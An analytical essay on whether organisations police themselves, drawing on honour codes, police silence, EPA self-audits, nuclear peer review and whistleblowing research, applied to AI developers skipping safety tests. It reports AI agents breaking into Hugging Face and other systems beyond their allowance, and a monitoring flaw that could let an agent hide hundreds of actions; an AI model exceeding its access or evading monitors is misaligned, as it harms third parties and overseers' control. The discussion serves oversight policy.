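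These results are encouraging for self-policing by staff, but the people who watched for breaches were also the ones a breach would harm. At an AI developer, someone who sees a colleague skip a safety test is usually not harmed by it.

### Honour codes

Students who see a classmate cheat are closer to that position. They may lose a little if the lecturer grades on a curve, but the cheating mostly doesn't affect them. A university with an honour code asks them to take responsibility for dealing with it anyway. Students typically sign a pledge, sit exams without supervision and run the hearings for those accused of cheating. Some codes also require them to report one another.

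From the early 1990s, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed students about nine kinds of cheating and found that those at colleges with honour codes consistently admitted to less. In a later survey by McCabe of more than 12,000 students on 48 campuses, cheating on tests was up to 50% lower at colleges with honour codes, and cheating on written work was a quarter to a third lower.

Some of that gap probably reflects selection, since a code gives students who dislike cheating a reason to choose a college and those who plan to cheat a reason to avoid it. Students also reported their own cheating, and those who had signed a pledge may have been more embarrassed to admit breaking it. In The Observer's *Research examines cheating* (2005), McCabe said he had once believed that codes would explain cheating on every campus, but "I was wrong". He had come to give more weight to a campus's "cheating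 culture", meaning how common students think cheating is and how far they accept it. *Cheating in academic institutions* (2001), a review of a decade of research, likewise ranks students' perceptions of their peers' behaviour as the most powerful influence, though it finds that codes can matter too.

Fear of punishment may also be part of why people obey such codes. McCabe studied at Princeton under its honour code in the 1960s, and he later concluded that he and many classmates obeyed it mainly because the university could expel them.

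Reporting by classmates does not seem to be why students cheat less under honour codes. Princeton's code requires students to report violations. Inside Higher Ed's *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code* cites a 2025 survey of 501 graduating seniors by the student newspaper. About 45% (roughly 220 people) had known of a violation and chosen not to report it, while 0.4% (two people) had reported one.

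In May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted, with one person opposed, to supervise every in-class exam for the first time since 1893 (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). The dean, Michael Gordin, gave two main reasons: cheating with AI tools on small devices is harder for classmates to spot, and students who do spot it fear being shamed on social media for reporting it. He wrote that if only students are in the room and they won't report, "then there is no check against misconduct" (quoted in WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*).

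Organisations can also punish members for staying silent. Several American military colleges do this through a "toleration clause", which makes it an offence to ignore someone else's offence. Merhar, Fash and Kuncel (2025) are sceptical of such clauses in *Navigating the Toleration Clause*. They cite a 1996 study of 335 schools that found none that both had such a rule and enforced it. Some students admitted that they would rather pretend they had seen nothing than risk being charged with failing to report, and cadets at West Point and the Air Force Academy became more tolerant of violations over their four years. When the University of Virginia dropped its clause after 1979, reporting fell at first and then recovered.

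*Dishonesty in academic environments* (McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield, 2001) found that stronger reporting requirements generally led to more reporting. But Merhar and colleagues say that by then McCabe no longer thought such requirements had a very strong influence. Even a requirement that doubled reporting, say from 1% to 2% of witnesses, would leave nearly all of them silent.

Merhar and colleagues report wide support among researchers for replacing a duty to report with a duty to act. Duke University made that change in 2006. At Hamilton College, a student who sees cheating can confront the person, consult a teacher, make a report or tap a pencil on the desk during the exam. Tapping a pencil is a very mild penalty, but it lets the cheat know that someone has noticed, much as a small first fine does for a farmer.

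Codes might also work by reminding students of their own standards. A famous experiment from 2008 seemed to support this. Its 229 participants solved number puzzles, and some could exaggerate their scores undetected. Among those, people who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 2.77 puzzles on average, compared with 4.22 for people who had listed books they read at school. People with no chance to cheat solved about three, so the reminder appeared to have eliminated cheating.

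*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, by Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), did not reproduce the original result. It combined 19 repetitions of the experiment, with 4,674 participants in total, following a protocol that the original researchers had approved. People who could cheat claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles on average after recalling the commandments (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31), which is consistent with no effect. A reminder of a rule that students have agreed to may work better than one from scripture. *Honor codes work*, a post on the blog bemusings, describes a 2023 study by Zhao and colleagues in which brief reminders of academic integrity policies reduced cheating. At an AI developer, a poster about integrity is unlikely to do much, but telling engineers exactly which tests they must run is more promising.

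### When the group protects the offender

The Princeton students who feared shaming expected it from their peers, not the university. In a sense, those peers were policing one another quite effectively, but they were enforcing a rule against informing on classmates.

Police forces have a stronger version of this rule, often called the code of silence. An officer depends on her partner in dangerous situations, and she may need other officers to support her account of what happened. If she reports one of them, help may arrive slowly or nobody may want to work with her. In the late 1960s, the New York officer Frank Serpico told superiors that colleagues were taking bribes. When nothing came of it, he took the story to the New York Times. A city commission later found that the corruption was widespread, so many officers must have known about it.

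Among police officers, the advantages of peer policing make it easier to punish colleagues who report misconduct. Officers quickly learn who has talked, don't need formal proof, and can start by shunning the person before moving to harsher punishment. *Armed and Dangerous*, an article on rule-following among police and soldiers, attributes the persistence of misconduct partly to the nature of their work and the institutions around them, which suggests that recruiting better people would not be enough. Shared values don't solve the problem either, because they include loyalty to colleagues.

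### A laboratory whose staff own shares

Peer policing is most likely to work when members can see a breach and agree that it is one, can respond mildly at first, don't depend on the offender, and suffer from the breach. A research laboratory meets some of these conditions far better than it meets others.

Colleagues on the same evaluation team can usually see whether a test ran. It is harder to see what other teams are doing, and Princeton's experience shows that a new tool can quickly make breaches harder to spot. Whether colleagues agree that something is a breach depends on the rule. Most engineers would accept that it is a breach to skip a biological-weapons test the company has promised to run. If they think the test is useless, however, they may excuse anyone who skips it. They are much less likely to agree that a model's reasoning has become too hard to read.

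A mild first response is the easiest condition for a developer to arrange. The developer could let any team member require a doubtful test to be repeated, without blaming anyone, and involve managers only if the team refuses or keeps making the same mistake. Independence is harder to arrange because, although two engineers of equal rank may be able to correct each other, neither can do much about the executive who sets the launch date and decides their pay.

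Shares matter most for the last condition. A farmer who catches his neighbour taking too much water gets more water himself, but an employee who owns shares can lose money by reporting a problem. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million in shares, close to what Kokotajlo stood to lose at OpenAI, and reporting a skipped test would delay a launch and lower the company's value by 2%. Her report would cost her $40,000. If 500 colleagues have similar holdings, it would cost them $20 million in total, and they may know whom to blame.

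Her shares also give her a reason to report the skipped test. If the test would have revealed a fault that later causes a disaster, her shares might lose 80% of their value, or $1.6 million. On money alone, she should report if her silence raises the chance of that loss by more than 2.5 percentage points. It may well do so if the fault is obvious and customers will discover it within weeks. For one missed test among dozens, she will probably put the figure lower, and she may hope to sell her shares before anything happens. The share price also leaves out most of the harm to people outside the company, who would bear the worst of a catastrophe. A developer could pay its safety testers only in salary, which would remove their own stake, although most of their friends at work would still own shares.

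## Do companies police themselves without an outside enforcer?

An employee who owns shares can lose money by reporting a skipped safety test. Her employer can also lose money by looking for one, because an audit of its own test logs may find breaches that a regulator will then punish. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that punishing companies for their employees' crimes can therefore discourage them from policing their staff. The company's fear of being fined matters here, rather than an engineer's fear of dismissal or a witness's fear of retaliation.

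### The cost of looking

Suppose a company's staff commit 100 offences a year. A regulator finds 10% of them and fines the company 10 for each, so the company expects to pay 100. The company then starts auditing its staff. Some of them behave better because they might get caught, and offences fall to 60. But the audits also produce reports and emails that can reach the regulator, which now finds 40% of offences. The company is fined for 24 offences instead of 10, so its fines rise to 240 even though its staff commit fewer offences.

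One remedy is to reduce the fine for offences that the company reports itself. A 75% reduction lowers the fine to 2.5 per offence, so reporting all 24 costs 60. Auditing is then cheaper than not auditing, as long as the audits themselves cost less than 40. If the reduction is below about 58%, the company does better not to audit.

The 75% reduction also fails if the audits find too many offences. If they uncovered all 60 and the company reported every one, it would pay 150, more than it paid when it knew nothing. A regulator could fix this by imposing heavier fines on companies that haven't looked for offences, though it would need some way to tell which companies had looked.

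Even a large penalty reduction encourages a company to confess only if staying silent is risky. Once the company has found an offence, it can confess and pay 2.5 or keep quiet and risk paying 10, so keeping quiet is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 25%. In the example, the regulator would have learned of those 24 offences anyway. If the regulator stopped investigating and nobody else could punish the company, even a 99% reduction would give the company no financial reason to confess.

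Regulators can learn of a company's problems from employees as well as inspectors. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, note that a company that investigates itself may make it more likely that a regulator learns of the problem, for example through a disgruntled employee. That risk gives the company a reason not to audit, but once the audit is finished, it also gives the company a reason to report the findings before an employee does.

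*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives two more arguments for rewarding confession. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to find people who come forward, and those people exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. An offender with a 10% chance of being fined 1,000 expects to lose 100, so he should confess if the fine for confessing is 99. Because 99 is so close to 100, the offer barely weakens deterrence. The authority must still pursue people who stay silent, because without the risk of being caught they would have no reason to confess.

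In this simple version the offender knows what he did. A company often doesn't know until it checks, so the law has to reward checking as well as confessing. American law had begun to do both by 1997, when *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) described a move away from holding companies strictly liable for their employees' wrongdoing. Under the newer rules, a company could reduce its liability by running a compliance programme or by reporting to the government. The programme is easier to fake than the report, since a company can hire a compliance department and give it nothing to do.

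### Chemical companies with and without penalties

The American chemical industry has tried policing itself both with and without a regulator's backing. In 1989 its trade association started the Responsible Care programme in response to the industry's poor public image (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. Until 2002 nobody outside the industry certified that they had done so, and the association had no penalties for members who fell short.

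In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program with other chemical companies. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the sample covered 1,500 companies and that they had allowed for differences in plant size and products (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members were reducing their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that effective industry self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

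Lenox's later review explains why such schemes struggle. Companies with the worst records may be the keenest to join, because they gain most from a better reputation. Once in, they may make little effort. Companies that stay out also benefit if the public comes to think better of the industry, so they have little reason to join and pay for improvements.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that plant size and products don't capture. The comparison therefore can't show that the programme slowed anyone down. But if it had been working well, one would expect its members to be ahead of other companies, and they weren't.

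The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took an approach closer to the worked example. Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* describes the agency's 1995 Audit Policy, which reduces or waives civil penalties for violations that a facility finds in a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days. The EPA can still inspect the facility and punish undisclosed violations.

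*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) used a large data set to examine which facilities disclosed violations under the EPA's self-disclosure policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken certain other enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. This fits the theory that companies weigh the risk of being caught against the penalty for disclosing, since a recent inspection makes discovery seem likelier and immunity reduces the penalty. However, an earlier analysis of the same policy found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased its use, so their effect is uncertain.

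The kinds of violations companies reported are more discouraging. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found in its ordinary work, and the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies were more likely to admit that they had failed to file a report than that they had released too much of a chemical. Perhaps audits are better at finding missing paperwork, or companies may have found more serious violations and decided that the penalty reduction wasn't enough reason to report them.

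*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether confession is a sign that a company has begun to police itself properly. In *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short reports that companies that committed to policing themselves later complied better, but only under certain conditions, including close attention from regulators. A separate comparison of 178 chemical facilities found no difference in later emissions between those that used the Audit Policy and those that did not. Formal enforcement actions were the best predictor of reductions.

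### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include engineers from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO grades each plant and tells the industry's chief executives how their plants compare.

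The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them. Like the farmers on Ostrom's canals, they stood to suffer when their neighbours broke the rules. The operators also had little to lose by helping one another, because most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers.

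Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. In Rees's account, peer review worked largely because a utility that ignored its peers could expect trouble from a regulator that could close its plant.

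His evidence is a history of one industry, so we can't use it to work out how much safer INPO made the plants than the regulator alone would have. But Peach Bottom is a useful case because the same peers made similar complaints before and after the shutdown, and the owner took them far more seriously afterwards.

### A one-page accord

AI developers have recently agreed to something like the early Responsible Care programme, with the addition of outside assessors. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and each company promised four things:

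1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the external assessor, and makes sure that the company deals with problems.

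*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies signed the accord voluntarily and that it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the promises "morally binding" and the approach self-policing. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could become self-policing by the industry.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own assessor, and two companies could both pass after very different examinations. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai argues that the audit promise has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may do this work.

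If a signatory skips its biological-weapons test, the internal team or the outside assessor is meant to notice, and the board committee is meant to order the company to run it. If the committee decides to launch without the test, the accord imposes no fine and gives no inspector the power to overrule the decision. The federal government could add stronger enforcement later. A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October.

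### Evaluators inside the company

The third promise has received the most attention, because outside assessors have usually seen little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. They may also need permission to publish. The nonprofit evaluator METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and disclosed at the top of the resulting post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it (METR, 2026).

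Most of these assessments tested a model from outside, shortly before release. But a model can cause harm while a company is training it or using it internally, and whether the company keeps its own rules depends on what happens inside the company. Embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access to systems and staff as an employee, are meant to close this gap. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports from the evaluators at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate serious findings.

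Developers and evaluators have since settled on quite different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers a short exercise at OpenAI, before the pledges, with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) gives the terms of the new agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with four organisations, including Apollo Research.

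| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Announced 15 October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Four months, agreed in November 2026 |
| People | Six | Two | Six |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Code, training data and unfinished versions of models, for agreed models, periods and questions |
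| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Staff outside the approved group | Staff OpenAI has not authorised, and material it withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not reveal the redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

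In three weeks, two researchers in the small pilot at OpenAI found several weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and the public can check little because OpenAI did not publish the full 61-page report.

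There is a good security reason for the redactions, since the report describes how to evade a monitoring system. Another possible reason, based on Arlen's argument, is that a detailed list of a company's failings is useful to anyone who wants to sue it. Both motives would produce the same redactions, so it matters a good deal whether evaluators can at least say that something is missing. The newer agreements, Anthropic's with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo, allow them to do so.

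METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than any evaluator has at OpenAI, but other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Readers who hear that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" may not realise that only some of them can publish bad news without approval.

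Embedded evaluators also avoid one conflict that employees face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator who reports a skipped test therefore doesn't reduce the value of her own or her colleagues' savings. She may still worry about being invited back, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and could choose more agreeable ones.

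### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

OpenAI's November agreements are broader than its summer pilot. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to work covertly against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will assess the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

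In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work and praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot access the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR's work is also narrower in scope than it had proposed. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the White House accord, which requires much less than employee-like access.

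His most serious complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could spend months studying a model's behaviour without learning that a team had skipped a required test. Transluce may come closer to such a check in early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect release decisions.

The interview rules are a particular obstacle to finding breaches of that kind. OpenAI selects the employees who may speak to Apollo, so the engineer who saw a colleague skip the test might not be among them. If she is, the company knows that she spoke. Apollo can't publish her account unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews. These would help more,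 especially now that OpenAI staff have seen the company dismiss Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, who dispute its accusations.

OpenAI can reasonably say that it has to start somewhere, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it calls these agreements a first phase and plans longer engagements later. It also has to protect trade secrets from evaluators who may soon assess a competitor. A rule against publishing unconfirmed remarks protects it from employees' mistaken claims as well as their honest ones.

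### Expertise and compulsion

The argument for leaving much of the policing to the companies is that few people outside a frontier developer understand how its newest models work or which tests would reveal a fault, and the tests change faster than a legislature can write rules about them. Publishing everything would not solve the problem either. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

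Companies also sometimes accept outside criticism voluntarily. Anthropic let METR review the section of its February 2026 risk report on automated AI research, and METR published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR, which published reviews of two sections of the next report, one on 20 October and the other on 5 November, according to METR's list of updates. This is some evidence that a company can police itself in good faith, but a company that wants a reputation for safety has a commercial reason to work with its critics, and that reason could disappear.

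The opposing argument is that companies will disclose only what suits them unless someone can make them disclose the rest. Turner, Scorah and Koch cite OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Reports followed of other incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. OpenAI had kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

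Some delay is normal while a company works out what happened, and a hurried announcement can expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. But these reasons are less convincing when a company discloses a problem just after somebody else has found out. The pattern also fits the evidence from the Audit Policy, where companies confessed mostly to minor violations even though they had a financial incentive to confess.

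Embedded evaluators weaken the argument from knowledge, because in the summer pilot two outsiders found flaws that OpenAI's own staff had missed. They needed inside access, and a company that grants access voluntarily can narrow or end it. Bank examiners in the United States also work inside the largest banks, but the law entitles them to see the books. If Anthropic refused to show METR a document, METR could embarrass Anthropic by complaining publicly, but it could not order the company to hand the document over.

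Courts can sometimes act as an outside enforcer. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit gives OpenAI and its competitors more reason to prevent incidents, but it could also make them more reluctant to record them, just as Arlen argued that fines made auditing unattractive. California could reduce that risk by treating developers more leniently when they report an incident promptly and before anyone else finds it.

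Such an offer would work better for break-ins than for skipped tests. Hugging Face could announce the July breach because its own systems were the target, so OpenAI had good reason to think the breach would become public even if it said nothing. A skipped biological-weapons test has no such victim, so unless an evaluator happens to be looking at that test, only the developer's own staff could reveal it.

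## How much misconduct do insiders uncover, and what does retaliation cost?

Most of the evidence on how often staff reveal wrongdoing comes from corporate fraud, because fraud tends to end in lawsuits and investigations that researchers can count. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) started with shareholder lawsuits over alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers dropped weak cases, such as those that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million, and kept 216. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud.

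Someone other than the company's own board and management revealed the misconduct in 152 of the cases. Employees revealed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5%, while the media and industry regulators revealed 13% each. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job is to look for misconduct, together revealed about 17%.

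Employees do well at uncovering fraud because they come across the evidence in their work, while an outsider has to look for it. Their true share may be higher than 17%, since a journalist credited with finding a fraud may have had a secret tip from an insider. Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that became public. If an accountant told her manager about a false invoice and he corrected it the same week, the case would not be in the sample because nobody would have sued.

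*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, covers more of those internal cases. It describes 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated, mostly of people stealing from their employers. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they started roughly a quarter of all the investigations. Another 14% of tips were anonymous, and some of those presumably came from employees too.

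### The frauds nobody finds

The 43% figure covers only detected frauds, so it overstates the share of all fraud that tips catch. If a company suffers 300 frauds and 100 come to light, 43 of them through tips, then tips caught 14% of the total. The figure can also rise without any increase in reporting, because other methods are finding less fraud. If the company cuts its audit team and audits find 20 fewer frauds, the same 43 tips will account for 54% of the 80 discoveries.

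To get the true rate, we need to know how much fraud stays hidden, which is hard to measure. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies until the Enron scandal. Its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers were searching them for the next Enron. The researchers could therefore see how much old fraud came out under closer scrutiny.

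Suppose Andersen's former clients were hiding 12 frauds in total, and an equal number of other companies were also hiding 12. Ordinary scrutiny reveals 3 at the other companies, while intense scrutiny reveals 9 at Andersen's former clients. Dividing 3 by 9 suggests that ordinary scrutiny finds a third of frauds. The true share is 3 out of 12, or a quarter, because even intense scrutiny missed some. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny detects.

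Dyck and colleagues estimated the share of corporate frauds that are detected. Their estimates ranged from 29%, using frauds that auditors detected, to 52%, using cases in which the SEC took action. Their best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They also estimated that about one in ten large public companies commits securities fraud in an average year.

These findings assume that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients before the collapse. Earlier research supports that assumption, despite the firm's reputation. The clients' new auditors, afraid of meeting Andersen's fate, may also have treated doubtful accounting as misconduct when they would normally have let it pass. That would make ordinary detection look worse than it is. The frauds are also only alleged, because the companies settled before a verdict.

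A rough estimate of one in three is probably too optimistic for skipped safety tests, though this is a guess. A company that fakes its profits often runs short of cash eventually, but a skipped test may never cause visible trouble.

### What hotline records show

Before staff go to a journalist or a regulator, they often try someone at work. Among people in the ACFE cases who reported to an individual rather than a formal channel, 32% went first to their direct supervisor. This works badly when the supervisor is responsible for the misconduct, so many companies also run an anonymous hotline. American public companies have had to provide one for accounting complaints since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

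*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 public companies, using the records of NAVEX, the largest provider of such systems. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% concerned business integrity, including bribery and falsified records, and 8% concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7% were about accounting, the subject the law had required hotlines for.

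Companies with more reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and pay less in government fines. According to the researchers' own summary of an earlier version, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much companies typically differ.)

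Stubben and Welch explain this by saying that most large companies have problems, and that the number of reports depends more on whether staff tell managers about them than on how much misconduct occurs. A manager who hears about harassment early can deal with it before the victim hires a lawyer. Edmondson gave the same explanation for the hospital error records.

But hotline use may have little to do with the fewer lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines heavily were older and more profitable, and tended to have stronger corporate governance. Companies with signs of manipulated earnings used theirs less. A competent board might both encourage staff to use the hotline and keep the company out of court by other means, so there would be fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. Stubben and Welch controlled for many differences between companies, but hotlines weren't assigned at random,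 and managers' decency is difficult to control for.

The safest lesson is that having no reports is weak evidence of good conduct. In an article reposted by NAVEX, the two researchers describe executives who had set a goal of zero reports, and point out that a company can easily reach it by not telling staff that the reporting system exists. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* covers 2.37 million reports from organisations with about 77 million employees, or roughly three for every 100 people. NAVEX sells hotlines, and its customers may be keener on them than most companies. Still, a developer with 3,000 staff would receive about 90 reports at that rate. If it received none, distrust of the hotline would be a likelier explanation than perfect conduct.

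Reporting outside the company also seems to have some effect. The accounting scholar Jaron Wilde found that companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints with the US Department of Labor misreported their finances less often afterwards than comparable companies did. Perhaps managers behaved better because they knew staff were willing to talk. But employees may be most likely to complain when conduct is at its worst, in which case some improvement would have followed anyway.

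### How often do reporters suffer for it?

Everything so far depends on witnesses being willing to speak, and their fear of retaliation has some basis. In the cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, 82% of the employees who revealed the fraud and whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result. Many told reporters they wouldn't do it again. More than a third of all the employees who revealed a fraud had concealed their identity.

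The 82% figure needs careful reading because it represents about 14 of 17 people. They had exposed frauds at very large companies, mostly in public, and the researchers relied on the whistleblowers' own accounts of why they lost their jobs. Some may already have been on their way out. An engineer who quietly asks her manager why a test is missing runs a much smaller risk. The sample also leaves out people who never reported because they expected severe retaliation.

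The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, surveys employees who have reported misconduct and asks whether they experienced retaliation. Those who say yes may have lost their jobs, or their colleagues may have stopped inviting them to meetings, and they judge the motive themselves. The survey rate therefore helps show how safe staff feel, but it can't be read as the chance of dismissal.

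In a 2005 meta-analysis, the psychologists Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran examined what correlates with retaliation rather than how common it is. They found that a reporter's circumstances seemed to predict retaliation better than her personal characteristics did. That is mildly encouraging, because a company can change how its managers treat reporters more easily than it can change who works there.

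None of this shows that fear of retaliation keeps people quiet. The best evidence on that comes from unemployment benefits. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment insurance, which make losing a job less costly. After an increase, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear had been holding people back.

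Another version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No such law exists, so the estimate is extrapolated from a much smaller change. The increase is substantial, but it also suggests that many witnesses would stay silent even if their jobs were safe.

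### One employee's decision

A worked example helps to show why. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer sees that a required test never ran. She thinks there is a 20% chance that reporting it will change anything and a 10% chance that it will cost her $2 million in equity. Let *V* be what success is worth to her in money, meaning the most she would pay to have the test run. She reports if

0.20 × *V* > 0.10 × $2 million

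The right-hand side is $200,000, so she reports only if *V* is more than $1 million. That is a high threshold for someone who would be protecting mostly strangers, and many people who care about safety would not meet it.

More generally, the threshold is the chance of retaliation times the loss, divided by the chance of success. A company or a government can influence any of the three, and halving the chance of retaliation lowers the threshold as much as doubling the chance of success.

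| Change | Chance that reporting works | Chance of losing $2 million | Success must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | $1 million |
| Protection that halves the risk | 20% | 5% | $500,000 |
| Anonymity in a large department | 10% | 2% | $400,000 |
| Anonymity in a team of three | 10% | 8% | $1.6 million |
| A credible response | 60% | 10% | $333,000 |
| A credible response that exposes her | 60% | 30% | $1 million |

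Legal protection encourages an employee to report misconduct only if she believes in it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had an effect, although their data ended only two years after it became law. Even if an employee can sue, recovering lost equity may take years, and she has to pay her rent in the meantime.

People tend to forget that an investigator may struggle to ask follow-up questions without knowing who sent a report. The example therefore assumes that an anonymous report is half as likely to succeed as a signed one. In a large department, anonymity is still worthwhile. But if only three people knew about the test, the employee's manager can probably guess who reported it. She would then do better to sign her name, because anonymity would halve her chance of success and leave most of the risk in place.

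A credible response makes the largest difference in the table, though partly because of the numbers chosen. The 1981 survey of US federal employees also suggested that a credible response matters. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) list doubt about whether regulators will investigate as one reason employees hold back, along with fear of retaliation and not knowing that reporting programmes exist.

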